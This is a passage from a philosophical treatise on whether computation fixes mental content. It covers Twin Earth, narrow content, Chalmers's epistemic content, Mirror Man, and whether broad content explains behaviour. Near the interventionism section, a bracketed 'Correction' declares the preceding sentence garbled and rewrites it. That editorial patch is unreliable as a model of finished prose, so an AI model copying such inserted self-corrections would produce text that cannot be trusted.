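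The comparison with water answers the charge that teleosemantics is absurd, but doesn't show that it is true. That depends on whether it gives the right contents for ordinary people and animals, and the frog and kimu examples leave this in doubt. Millikan's argument about kinds is also open to challenge. If a thousand Swampmen appeared, each a copy of a different person, a psychologist who knew only about humans could predict their behavior fairly well. Millikan would say that the predictions work only because each Swampman resembles a human, and that this is a matter of logic, not a law of nature, but a psychologist might reasonably not care.

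Swampman runs the same computation as Davidson and is in the same state. If he has no beliefs, then no computation that Davidson runs guarantees having beliefs, and the same argument applies to any other thinker. A claim about what a computation guarantees covers merely possible cases, so it doesn't matter that, as a biologist told Millikan, large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when the right amino acids merely collide. The same question would arise, without any chemistry, for a computer whose memory filled up at random with the right program.

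But Swampman also has an exact copy of Davidson's brain. On the theories that deny him beliefs, a brain doesn't guarantee beliefs either, and a machine could have the history he lacks. Even without beliefs, he might still have a mind. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows that he could have experiences without content, and someone who thinks that experience depends only on causal organization could say that the right computation guarantees a mind of that kind, with experiences but no beliefs.

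## Narrow content: the part of a belief that computation might fix

Adam and Twin Adam have different beliefs, yet they reason alike, and each goes to the tap when he is thirsty. Many philosophers have concluded that the twins' beliefs have both a broad content, which differs between them, and a narrow content, which they share. If so, a computation could perhaps fix the narrow content, and the twins' surroundings would determine the rest.

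Kripke's story of Pierre gives another reason to want narrow content. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a city called "Londres", and comes to believe that it is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from the people around him, and comes to believe that London is not pretty. He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. The broad contents of his two beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre has made no mistake in reasoning and could not discover the contradiction by thinking harder. Narrow content is supposed to capture the difference between his two ways of thinking about London.

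An obvious candidate for narrow content is a description. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor once suggested that the twins both believe, roughly, that all the drinkable, transparent stuff that people sail on is wet. Putnam (1982) rejected the project in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*. He said he would translate the Twin Earth word simply as "water", sometimes with a footnote about XYZ, and that introducing "contents" for psychology's sake only added one obscure thing to another.

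Descriptions also have a more specific problem, because the words in them can mean different things for different duplicates. If the "liquids" on another planet were very fine powders, its inhabitants' word "liquid" would apply to powders. We could replace "liquid" with another description, but the words in that description might have the same problem, and it isn't clear that we would ever reach words that mean the same for all duplicates.

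### A function from contexts to contents

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor stopped trying to put the shared content into words. Whatever the twins share, it gives Adam a belief about water on Earth and gives Twin Adam a belief about twater on Twin Earth. So Fodor took the narrow content to be a function in the mathematical sense, which takes a context as input and gives a broad content as output. If N is the function for the state that both twins express by saying "water is wet", then:

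- N(Earth) = that water is wet
- N(Twin Earth) = that twater is wet

The context includes where the thinker acquired the concept, so Adam doesn't start thinking about twater as soon as he lands on Twin Earth. The twins have the same N and differ only in their contexts.

N is probably not about anything. Suppose Lake Superior were full of XYZ, and both twins thought, "Lake Superior is full of water." Twin Adam's thought would be true and Adam's false, so the function they share is neither true nor false until we add a context. Fodor himself saw this as a problem, since it makes N only a potential content. Egan's answering machines have the same kind of function, since what the recording means depends on whether it plays in a single person's home or at the hotel. Nobody would say that the recording also has a third meaning that is the same in both places.

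We also can't state N in English, because "water is wet" already has a broad content. Stephen Stich suggested writing "[water is wet]", in brackets, for the content shared by everyone who believes that water is wet and by all their physical duplicates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives Adam the same narrow content as an expert chemist, who thinks about water very differently. It would also give the same narrow content to Pierre's two names for London, which narrow content was supposed to distinguish.

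To work out N for a new context, we have to imagine Adam in the same state in that context, and Ned Block asked what has to stay the same for it to count as the same state. If only the shape of an inner symbol has to stay the same, the symbol will mean that dogs have fur in some contexts. If the state's broad content has to stay the same, N will always yield water. Keeping its narrow content the same would give the right results, but narrow content is what we were trying to define.

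A computationalist's natural answer is to keep the computation the same. Stephen White's version of the theory comes close, since it considers only contexts that contain a functional duplicate of the thinker. Block objected that two people who aren't functional duplicates could then never share a narrow content, and that all of a thinker's narrow contents would change whenever the thinker learned anything. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

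### The links between one thought and another

In 1986, Block proposed that a state's narrow content depends on its conceptual role. A state's conceptual role is the part of its causal role that concerns reasoning and decision, including how it helps connect what a person senses to what they do. Adam's "water" thoughts lead him from "it's raining" to "water is falling", and from "I'm thirsty" and "there's water in the jug" to reaching for the jug. Twin Adam's "water" thoughts have the same links.

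Of the three proposals, this one suits computationalists best, because the links are causal transitions between states, which a combinatorial-state automaton specifies. The automaton doesn't specify when a thought is true. The links among Adam's states would be the same whether his lakes contained water, XYZ or nothing. Block left open whether conceptual role is itself a kind of content or only helps to determine one.

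Even "and", which fits the conceptual role theory better than most words, raises a difficulty. Logicians usually explain which inferences are good by starting from the fact that "P and Q" is true if P and Q are both true and false otherwise. The conceptual role theory starts from the inferences instead, but people also make bad ones. If Adam tends to infer "P and Q" from "P" when he is tired, that is one of his causal links too, and we can't learn from a description of his links that he shouldn't make the inference.

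The more famous objection is holism. Suppose Adam learns that salt lowers the freezing point of water. His "water", "salt" and "ice" thoughts gain new links. If every link helps determine a concept's content, all three concepts have changed, along with any others whose roles involve them. Adam could then never change his mind about water, because after any new discovery he would have a different concept. He also couldn't share a belief with a neighbour who hadn't heard about the salt.

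Two systems running the same computation share every link, so holism doesn't threaten the claim that computation fixes conceptual role. But holism does make conceptual role less useful as a kind of content. We explain many people's behaviour by saying that they wanted water and thought there was some in the jug, and an explanation that applied only to Adam and his duplicates would be nearly worthless.

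To count only the links that belong to the concept, and ignore those that reflect Adam's opinions, we would have to say which are which, and Burge and Wikforss disagree even about whether "arthritis affects only the joints" is part of the concept of arthritis. It seems better to require only that Adam's and his neighbour's roles be very similar, rather than identical. That still requires a way of comparing two networks when each state is identified only by its links to the others.

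### Earth and Twin Earth, considered as actual

In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) tried to give narrow content its own truth conditions. He treats Twin Earth as a way our own world might be, rather than as a distant planet. We can think about such a world in two ways.

To consider a world with XYZ in its lakes as actual is to suppose that we live there and that the stuff in our lakes has always been XYZ. On that supposition, we should conclude that water is XYZ. To consider the same world as counterfactual is to accept that our lakes contain H₂O and ask how things would have been if they had contained XYZ. If Putnam and Kripke are right, there would then have been no water in them. The difference shows up in English conditionals. "If the lakes contain XYZ, then water is XYZ" sounds right, but "if the lakes had contained XYZ, then water would have been XYZ" does not.

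Two-dimensional semantics keeps track of both ways of thinking. For the thought "there is water in the lakes", the results are:

| | Lakes of H₂O, considered as counterfactual | Lakes of XYZ, considered as counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| **Lakes of H₂O, considered as actual** | True | False |
| **Lakes of XYZ, considered as actual** | False | True |

Adam's lakes contain H₂O, so the top row gives the broad content of his thought, which Chalmers calls its subjunctive content, and the bottom row gives the broad content of Twin Adam's. The narrow content, which Chalmers calls epistemic content, is on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where we judge each world supposing it is the actual one. Both entries there are "true". The twins share the whole table, including its diagonal, and only the facts about their lakes determine which row applies to each.

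The table for "water is H₂O" has "true" twice in the top row and "false" twice in the bottom row. The top row fits Putnam's claim that water could not have been anything else. The diagonal contains one "true" and one "false", which is why people had to do chemistry to find out that water is H₂O.

Chalmers defines epistemic content more exactly in terms of scenarios. A scenario is a fully detailed way the world might be, for all anyone could know without experience, with one individual marked as "me" and one time marked as "now". Without these marks, someone in a universe that contains both planets couldn't work out which liquid is water. A scenario verifies a thought if accepting the scenario as actual would lead an ideal reasoner to accept the thought. The thought's epistemic content is the resulting function from scenarios to truth values.

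Burge's patient Alf fits this scheme if he defers to other speakers. His concept of arthritis then picks out, in each scenario, whatever the people around the marked individual call "arthritis". If Alf accepted that doctors around him also used the word for ailments of the thigh, he should conclude that he could have arthritis in his thigh, and so should his counterpart in the other community. In one scenario for Pierre, "Londres" names a lovely city far away and "London" names the ugly one he lives in. That scenario verifies both of his beliefs, which explains why he isn't irrational.

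This avoids the main problems with Fodor's function. An epistemic content is true or false in a scenario whether or not Adam's thought occurs there, so we don't have to decide what to keep the same. For example, the thought "someone is thinking" is false in a scenario without thinkers. Holism is also less of a problem, because learning about salt changes which scenarios Adam believes he might be in, but it doesn't usually change what he should conclude about water if he is in a given one.

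The account presupposes a good deal of understanding. Adam can consider a scenario only under some description, and Chalmers requires that description to use semantically neutral words, roughly those for which no Twin Earth story can be told. His argument that epistemic content is narrow depends on this requirement. Neutral words must have the same content for Adam and his duplicate, so when Adam supposes that a scenario is actual, his duplicate must be supposing the same thing.

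But then the neutral words must already have a content that duplicates share. Chalmers derives a narrow content for "water" from the narrow contents of other words, and someone like Millikan, who thinks Swampman has no thoughts, won't grant Chalmers those other contents. Sarah Sawyer objects that we have no suitable neutral words. Chalmers can reply that thinkers can grasp an epistemic content without being able to put it into words. This helps with "water" but doesn't explain how anyone understands a scenario in the first place.

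Chalmers doesn't claim to have explained what makes a physical system have narrow content. He suggests that a thinker's dispositions to judge, suitably idealised, might be enough, but he sees two obstacles. The idealisation depends on how the thinker *ought* to reason, and we describe the dispositions themselves in terms of content. His account can still be a good definition of narrow content, but a computationalist also needs the explanation.

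Epistemic content also fails to distinguish some thoughts. "Two and two make four" and "pi is irrational" are true in every scenario, so they have the same epistemic content, although a child can believe the first without having heard of pi. Chalmers accepts that such cases call for a more fine-grained kind of content.

### Mirror Man

In *Narrow Content* (2018), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that no kind of narrow content can serve the purposes philosophers have wanted it for, such as explaining what people do or what they can know without experience. They accept that narrow content exists in a trivial sense. If we assigned the content "two and two make four" to every thought, duplicates would always share their contents. To be interesting, an assignment has to meet some further condition. A natural minimum is that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought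 occurs, should determine whether the thought is true.

To specify the circumstances, we need a thinker and a time as well as a possible world. Suppose Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks, "I am in room 250." Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is in room 251, so whether a thought is true can depend on who thinks it. It can also depend on when, since Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself exactly, can have the same thought twice and be right only once. Chalmers's scenarios already include both the thinker and the time.

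Mirror Man is harder to deal with. The left half of his brain is a perfect mirror image of the right half. On his left is a man called Kit, and on his right is a wax figure that looks exactly like Kit. Each half of his brain produces a thought that he would express by saying "Kit is human", but the one on the left is about the man and the one on the right is about the wax figure. The two thoughts are alike in every inner respect, so they must have the same narrow content. Yet only the thought about the man is true, even though both belong to the same thinker, at the same time, in the same world.

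We could add the thought itself to the circumstances. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) point out in *Précis of narrow content* that we could then give every thought the same content and let the circumstances account for all the differences in truth. They also use Mirror Man to argue against the idea that narrow content explains good reasoning. He can safely infer his left-hand thought from itself, but if he infers the right-hand thought from it, he goes from a truth to a falsehood. A difference in narrow content can't explain why only one of these inferences is safe, because the two thoughts have the same narrow content. Pierre's case was supposed to show that narrow content could explain this sort of difference.

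Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the argument a formidable stumbling block for future internalists. Some critics dispute how the case is described. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers, and Chalmers suggests that mirror images aren't exact duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the book contains similar examples that these replies don't cover. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none of them refutes internalism.

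Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the book doesn't separate indexical thoughts from others, and that many of its arguments are therefore irrelevant to whether content is narrow. This objection answers the room 250 example well, since everyone already knew that "I" refers to different people depending on who uses it. It is less clear that it answers the version of Mirror Man that uses the name "Kit", which isn't an indexical in the ordinary sense.

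Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, think the book leaves out the most important condition, that a thought must represent the content we assign to it. A thought about lunch does not represent that two and two make four, so the trivial assignments fail this condition. Bourget and Mendelovici suggest that each of Mirror Man's thoughts picks out its object as "the person that caused *this* experience". The two thoughts involve two distinct experiences, even though these are exactly alike, so the thoughts can differ in content without depending on his surroundings.

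The drawback of this reply is that exact duplicates no longer have to share their contents, because Varnsen's experiences are not his duplicate's. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that the resulting view is too weak to be very interesting. Chalmers thinks it is still "internalist enough to be interesting", which seems fair as a reply on behalf of internalism.

Content that involves one of Adam's own particular experiences doesn't help computationalists, because no computation can guarantee it. Another system could run the same computation without having that experience. Every system that runs it could share the general pattern, "the person that caused this experience", but the pattern is neither true nor false until we say which experience is meant. Computationalists can accept this, because they never expected computation to settle what a thought refers to. Mirror Man shows that whatever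 does settle reference can differ between two thoughts in the same head.

### From physical duplicates to computational duplicates

Suppose that some useful kind of narrow content exists after all. It would still not follow that computation fixes it, because there are two claims to distinguish:

- **Physically narrow:** any two thinkers in the same inner physical state share the content.
- **Computationally fixed:** any two systems that run the same computation, and are in the same state of it, share the content.

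A silicon system with the same organization as Adam's brain is his computational duplicate but not his physical duplicate. So a property can be physically narrow without being computationally fixed. For example, any exact physical copy of Adam's brain has the same mass as the original, but the silicon system may be much heavier.

Conceptual roles pass the stricter test most easily, provided that the silicon system has matching inputs and outputs. Fodor's function passes if a silicon Adam who had grown up on Earth would have beliefs about water. The theories of content in the previous section give little reason to doubt this, since they appeal to factors like causes, training and selection, none of which requires neurons.

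Chalmers holds that a thinker's functional organization and conscious experience together determine epistemic content. Since he argues that systems with the same organization have the same experiences, he can conclude that computation fixes epistemic content too. Someone who rejects his argument about switching between neurons and silicon can accept his account of narrow content and still deny that computation fixes such content.

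The gap matters most to philosophers who base narrow content on experience. Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, describes Brian Loar as giving experience a foundational role of this kind. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue as follows:

1. Some content depends on conscious experience alone.
2. Conscious experience depends only on what is inside the thinker.
3. So some content depends only on what is inside the thinker.

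Both premises are controversial. Some externalists think that even the way an experience feels depends on the surroundings. Defenders of the premises point to a brain in a vat that is physically just like yours, which they say would have your experiences and many of your contents. But this example covers only physical duplicates. If Harnad is right that a silicon system might feel nothing, then Adam's silicon duplicate could lack all the content that depends on experience. If it had experiences but saw blue where Adam sees red, its concept of red could have a different narrow content from his. To conclude that computation fixes this kind of content, we would have to replace the second premise with the claim that experience depends only on causal organization.

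Even with that claim, Chalmers can say only that a computation is enough, given the laws of nature, for a content that depends on experience. He thinks that a physical copy of our world without any experience is possible in principle, and that only those laws connect physical systems with experience.

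## Whether broad content can explain what a locally driven machine does

Oscar is thirsty, sees a glass on the table and reaches for it. If asked why, he would say that he wanted water and thought there was some in the glass. His twin on Twin Earth makes exactly the same movement but has never had a thought about water, so what Oscar's desire is for can seem to make no difference to what his arm does. In that case it would matter much less, at least to psychology, that a computation can't fix broad content, because whatever moves Oscar would be in the computation anyway.

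### Three claims that conflict

Each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. Only properties that a person shares with every internal duplicate causally explain what the person does.
2. Internal duplicates can differ in the broad contents of their beliefs and desires.
3. The broad contents of a person's beliefs and desires causally explain what the person does.

Anyone convinced by Putnam and Burge accepts that duplicates can differ in broad content. They then have to say either that broad content doesn't explain behaviour, or that something besides a person's inner properties can explain it.

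A vending machine shows why the first claim is attractive. The machine sells a can of lemonade for a quarter and tests each coin by its shape and weight. A quarter is genuine because the United States Mint struck it, but the machine can't detect where a coin was made, so a perfect forgery also buys a can. Oscar's brain seems to be in the same position. His nerve cells respond to signals from other nerve cells, not to which liquid he grew up drinking. Fodor's formality condition applies the same idea to computers.

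Still, "the can came out because I put a quarter in" is a perfectly acceptable thing to say, and much of the disagreement is about why.

### Ignoring what duplicates don't share

Stephen Stich would give up the claim that broad content explains behaviour. His principle of autonomy, quoted in Wilson's *The Mind beyond Itself* (2000), is that psychologists should concern themselves with states that "supervene on the current, internal, physical state of the organism". Believing that water is wet doesn't supervene on that state, so psychology should do without it. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich recalls that he offered little support for the principle because he thought it was obvious and widely shared.

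Fodor did offer support, by appealing to what sciences in general do. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning what the things are able to bring about.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic physical properties.
3. So if psychology is a science, it should classify mental states only by what depends on a person's intrinsic physical properties.

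Wilson replies that the two premises need different notions of a causal power. If causal powers are intrinsic by definition, the second premise is true, but many sciences don't follow the rule in the first premise. Biologists classify animals into species partly by ancestry, and sociologists classify people as criminals by their relation to the law. If causal powers include whatever a thing can do because of its relations to other things, the first premise is more plausible but the second is false.

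Wilson's main example is the victims of the Hiroshima bombing. They belong to this class because of their history, and some causal generalizations are true of them, such as that many developed cancers. An internalist can answer that damaged cells cause the cancers, and that the history is only a convenient way to find the people with those cells. In the same way, physicists replaced weight, which depends on gravity, with mass, which doesn't. Wilson accepts that classifications sometimes develop like this. But Fodor needs them all to be provisional in this way, and that doesn't follow from the fact that scientists look for causes.

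Stich's principle needs an argument about psychology in particular. An economist has good reason to distinguish real quarters from forgeries, but an engineer repairing a vending machine does not. We can't infer from the existence of economics whether a psychologist is more like the economist or the engineer.

### Reaching and fetching

An externalist might say that the twins do different things, because Oscar fetches water and his twin fetches XYZ. If we describe behaviour broadly in this way, there is a difference in behaviour for the difference between their desires to explain.

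But what Oscar fetches depends on where he is now. If he were in his twin's kitchen, he would want water and come back with XYZ. Fodor therefore held that we should compare causal powers across contexts, by asking what each twin would do if both were in the same place. *Content and Context* (Baker, 1994) reports that Fodor admitted this doesn't remove every difference. Wherever the twins say "water, please", Oscar is asking for water and his twin is asking for twater.

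Fodor's 1991 paper "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" was meant to deal with this remaining difference. He proposed that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal powers only if its link to the difference in their effects is not conceptual. We need no experiment to discover that desires for water lead people to seek water and desires for twater lead them to seek twater. The link is conceptual because we describe the actions by the desires behind them. Fodor thought other relational properties, such as being a planet, would pass this test.

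Stich pointed out a way round this condition. Suppose water is President Bush's favourite drink. It is not a conceptual truth that someone who thinks about Bush's favourite drink will seek water, since Bush might have preferred something else. Fodor didn't want such differences to count either, so he strengthened the condition. Whatever further property water-seeking happens to have, it is still a conceptual truth that someone whose thoughts lead to water-seeking does something with that property. Fodor contrasted this with a case in which thinking about topology causes headaches. Since headaches are painful, thinking about topology then leads to pain, but we have to discover that the thoughts cause the headaches.

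Baker replies with an example about a quiz show. In one community "jade" applies to both jadeite and nephrite, as in ours, and in another it applies only to jadeite. Two contestants, one in each community, are physical duplicates, and neither knows that there are two minerals. Each host holds up a piece of nephrite, and each contestant says, "The stone is jade." The first contestant wins the grand prize and retires, while the second goes back to a dreary job. The difference in the broad content of their beliefs is linked to whether their answers win, but the link isn't conceptual, because the same beliefs wouldn't win anything outside a quiz.

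The example passes Fodor's test, as Baker needed, but it is less convincing as a case of broad content making a difference. The community's use of "jade" determines both what the first contestant's belief is about and whether her answer is right. If she had guessed "jade" without believing anything about the stone, she would still have won. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) argues separately that Fodor interprets his condition inconsistently and that no consistent interpretation gives the results he wanted.

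Fodor could instead restrict psychology to bodily movements, but Davis (1987), in *Individualism and Theories of Action*, argued that this also causes problems. Suppose Burge's patient Alf rubs his thigh because he believes he has arthritis there. In the other community he rubs it without having that belief. If this is the very same act, Davis argued, the belief can't be a cause of it in either community, since an event couldn't have had different causes from the ones it had. If it is a different act, then behaviour can change when nothing inside Alf does. An internalist can answer that one inner state causes the rubbing in both communities, with a different content in each. That avoids the dilemma, but only by conceding that the content isn't what makes the state a cause.

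Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, denies that broad descriptions of behaviour require broad causes. Oscar got water because his inner state moved his hand to the glass, and because the glass contained water. Both parts of this explanation are legitimate, and neither refers to what his desire was for. Christopher Peacocke objected that adding facts about the surroundings may explain how a creature interacts with its environment, but not how it comes to be in states that by their nature involve the environment. Egan answers that a science may reclassify what it explains, as physics did when it abandoned everyday categories.

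Describing behaviour broadly allows broad content a role in explaining it, but doesn't show that broad content has any effect on Oscar's arm. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, does not want to rest the case for broad content on such descriptions. He wants to show that broad content can also help explain what both twins do, which is simply to reach out.

### What wired the machine

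In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske looked for the explanation in the past, distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process at a particular moment, while a structuring cause explains why the system is set up so that this trigger leads to that result.

A vending machine releases a can of lemonade when someone inserts a quarter. The coin's origin has no effect on the mechanism, which responds only to its shape and weight. But people built the machine to accept discs of that shape and weight because such discs are usually money, so the origins of coins in general help explain why the mechanism exists.

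Dretske thought broad content could explain behavior through learning. Suppose Oscar has an inner state, W, that indicates the presence of water. In childhood, when W occurred and he reached out, he got a drink. The reward strengthened the connection between W and reaching, so that W now makes him reach when he is thirsty. On this account, W causes reaching *because* it indicated water, and what W indicated is its content. So broad content explains why W leads to reaching in Oscar. His twin's inner state came to cause reaching because it indicated XYZ.

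Jaegwon Kim, whom Yablo quotes, asked how facts about distant places and times could help explain what a person does now. Oscar's childhood changed his brain, and that change would move his arm in the same way whatever had caused it. Swampman, who has the same wiring but did not acquire it by learning, would reach for the glass too. Dretske could reply that he was explaining why W produces reaching, not why the arm moved at noon, because he took behaviour to be the whole process in which an inner state produces a movement. This is a fair answer, but it changes the question from what moved Oscar's arm to how he came to be the sort of person whose arm moves like that.

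The explanation may not favour *water* over other contents either. The connection grew stronger because the liquid quenched his thirst, and XYZ would have done this equally well. A vending machine manufacturer, by contrast, cares a great deal whether the discs are money.

### Ensuring that something moves the arm

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit allowed that broad content doesn't itself produce effects. They argued, in papers from the late 1980s and 1990, that a property can explain an effect by "programming" for it, that is, by ensuring that another property is present to produce it. In one of their examples, a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule broke the glass by hitting it in the right spot, but the temperature made it practically certain that some molecule would. If we mention only the molecule, we miss that the flask would have cracked without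 it.

This accounts well for "the can came out because I put a quarter in". The Mint makes its quarters to a standard, so a genuine quarter is practically certain to have the right shape and weight. Likewise, if Oscar wants water and believes there is some in the glass, he is practically certain to be in some inner state that will move his hand toward the glass, and we needn't know which state it is.

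However, the twin's desire for twater ensures the same movement. A more serious problem is that many properties ensure an effect without explaining it. Being a quarter struck in Denver on a Tuesday ensures that a coin has the right shape and weight, but where and when it was struck don't help explain why the machine dispenses lemonade. The programming account needs to restrict how much irrelevant detail an explanation may include.

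Yablo's principle of proportionality supplies one. A cause should be enough for its effect without including more than the effect required. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, then the redness of a scarlet tile is a better cause of its pecking than the tile's being scarlet, because it would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states the principle with two definitions. One candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. One state is *part* of another if the other is a more specific way of being in it, as drinking is part of guzzling. Then a state causes an effect only if:

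- none of its own parts screens it off, and
- it screens off anything of which it is a part.

At first, this seems to count against broad content. Oscar's twin is in the same inner state but doesn't want water. If Oscar had been in that state without wanting water, he would still have reached. So once his inner state is fixed, his desire for water makes no further difference to whether he reaches.

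Yablo's answer depends on whether the inner state is *part* of the desire. Wanting water while thinking of it as the clear stuff that comes out of taps has a narrow state as a part, and Yablo agrees that such "thick" desires are not proportional to the movement. A "thin" desire is just wanting water, however one thinks of it. Someone can have it by thinking of water as H₂O, or as what the doctor told them to drink. No particular narrow state is part of the thin desire, so the principle doesn't disqualify it.

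To disqualify thin desires, a critic would need a much stronger principle, that a cause must screen off *every* other candidate and that no candidate may screen it off. Yablo calls this superproportionality and argues that almost nothing would meet it. If each comparison could equally well go either way, he calculates a 56% chance that two candidates would eliminate each other, and a 98% chance that none of five would survive. (The calculation treats the candidates' chances as independent. They aren't, since two candidates can't both beat each other. Correcting this lowers the figure for two to 50% but leaves the figure for five at about 98%.)

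This shows that the thin desire isn't ruled out, but not that it is the best explanation. Yablo offers some models of how it could be the best explanation. In one, he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He might think of the city in many ways, which have nothing in common from the inside except that they are all ways of thinking of Paris, so the broad description is the only manageable one that covers all the cases. In another, he wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the questions or the facts about snacks had been different and his beliefs had differed to match, so the match between his beliefs and the world explains the prize.

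The Paris model suits Oscar fairly well, because people who want water think of it in many ways and tend to reach for glasses of it. But wanting water, however one thinks of it, isn't quite enough. Someone who wanted what the doctor ordered, which was water, but didn't realise that this was what the glass contained, would want water and leave it on the table. Pierre had the same problem with London. So the thin desire explains Oscar's reaching only if we can assume that he would recognise water when he saw it, as we usually can. The game-show model explains success, such as Oscar's getting water into his mouth, more than it explains his movements.

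### Changing the content and leaving the syntax alone

The accounts so far rely on judgments about which explanation is better. Interventionism, a theory of causal explanation that James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock developed, offers a test instead. A factor C is causally relevant to an outcome B if some intervention on C would change B. An intervention must change C without affecting B by a separate route. Otherwise a barometer would count as a cause of storms, because both change with air pressure.

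Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, applies this to psychology. Psychologists explain what people think and do by describing how their thoughts and actions would have differed if an intervention had changed some factor, including their own psychological states. His earlier paper, *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, applied interventionism to the worry about content.

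Suppose Oscar is thirsty, and compare three cases. "Syntax" here means the formal properties of his inner symbols, which Fodor said computation responds to.

| What we do to Oscar | Syntax of his belief | What he believes is in the glass | Does he reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | Water | Yes |
| Give him his twin's past and surroundings | Unchanged | XYZ | Yes |
| Convince him that someone filled the glass with bleach | Changed | Bleach | No |

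If Oscar had his twin's past, his thoughts would differ in content but not in syntax, and his arm would move in the same way. By this test, the difference between water and XYZ is irrelevant to the movement.

Rescorla's account covers mental outcomes as well as behaviour, so we could look for a difference in Oscar's next thought, which might be that he is about to drink water. If we give him his twin's past, this becomes a thought about XYZ. But the new past changes the content of both thoughts, and the change doesn't reach the later thought through the earlier one, so this isn't a proper intervention on the earlier thought. Similarly, falling air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm, so rigging the barometer won't produce a storm.

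The bleach case gives the opposite result, and it is much closer to how we actually change people's minds. A defender of broad content can say that it is the right test, and that we shouldn't insist on keeping the syntax fixed. Nobody can change the temperature of soup while holding fixed the motion of every molecule in it, and nobody concludes that temperature is causally irrelevant. But broad content differs from temperature, because the twins show that it can vary while everything inside them stays the same. A test that lets the syntax vary is also too easy to pass. If we replace the quarter with a wooden token, no can comes out, but this doesn't show that the machine responds to whether a coin was made at the Mint.

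The result therefore depends on what we are allowed to hold fixed. Rescorla rejects the widespread view that digital computation is the manipulation of formal syntax. If he is right, there may be no purely formal symbol in Oscar's head that stays the same while its content varies. But we could still hold Oscar's physical state fixed, and his arm would still move. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* argues that content can be causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it, because one physical state can realise several computations. Researchers can also go beyond thought experiments and intervene on the activations of neural networks, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) treats as a test bed for such ideas.

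I think the most defensible verdict is that broad content passes as a handle and fails as a mechanism.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "On this test, then, changing what Oscar believes is a good way to change what he does, but the difference between believing in water and believing in XYZ does nothing to his arm."]

### Which generalizations are worth having

In a 1993 essay on mind-body causation and explanatory practice, Burge argued that we have better reason to trust explanations that mention beliefs and desires than to trust any metaphysical theory of causation that would rule them out. "He wanted water" explains why Oscar reached for the glass, and lets us predict that he will try the tap if the glass is empty. On Burge's view, if a theory of causation implies that this is not an explanation, we should reject the theory.

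Burge is surely right that we should keep explaining what people do by what they want. But we also successfully explain what the machine does by saying "I put a quarter in", and that success doesn't show that the machine responds to where coins were made. A practice can work well even if people are wrong about why it works. Burge gives us grounds for confidence that content explains behaviour, but they don't explain how it does so.

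Wilson (1994), in *Causal Depth, Theoretical Appropriateness, and Individualism in Psychology*, argues that broad explanations sometimes explain more than narrow ones. One reason he gives is causal depth. Roughly, an explanation is deep if the cause it gives would have led to the outcome even if the steps in between had been different. Suppose Oscar finds the glass empty and the tap dry, then walks to a stream. We could explain each movement by the inner state just before it, but this would leave out that the movements all take him toward water. If the tap had worked, he would have made different movements and still ended up with water.

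An internalist who says Oscar wanted "clear, drinkable stuff" doesn't explain the pattern quite as well, because Oscar might refuse a bottle if a chemist told him it held only a lookalike. Narrow content of Chalmers's kind can allow for this, since it includes a connection to whatever liquid is around the thinker. So the pattern doesn't refute internalism, but it does make it harder to give a narrow explanation as simple as "he wanted water".

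Egan thinks such considerations favour narrow classification, because a theory that ignores surroundings applies to more cases. In an example she adapts from Martin Davies, a part of one creature's visual system, the visex, computes how far away things are by comparing the images in the two eyes. Another creature's hearing system has a physically identical part, the audex, which computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two parts, neither creature would behave any differently. A theory that describes only the mathematical function they compute covers both parts, but a theory that describes the visex as representing distance doesn't cover the audex.

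But a theory can be general in more than one way. A narrow theory covers Oscar and his duplicates wherever they live, while a broad one covers everyone who wants water, including a chemist, a child and someone who knows it only as "eau", even though their brains may have very little in common. Since people who want water are common and no one has ever met a duplicate of Oscar, broad classification is more useful for explaining why people in general go to the tap.

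Egan's narrow classification is better for explaining how a mechanism works, but she doesn't discard broad content even there. Someone who knew only the mathematical function wouldn't know that the visex had anything to do with seeing. Egan holds that we need to interpret its states as representing distance to explain how the creature sees depth, though the states don't have that content essentially. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against her that in some areas of neuroscience content is part of the explanation, not merely a helpful way of presenting it. On either view, we couldn't tell from a complete description of the computation that the creature was judging distances.

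## Whether surroundings decide which computation a system performs

The argument that no computation guarantees a belief about water assumed that which computation a system performs depends only on what is inside it. Computational externalists think it also depends on the system's surroundings, so two physically identical machines could compute different things. (That parts of a computation can lie outside the individual is a further claim.) Someone can be an externalist about content without being one about computation. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, accepts that contact with water affects what people's thoughts are about, but denies that it affects the computations underlying those thoughts.

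### One device with several truth tables

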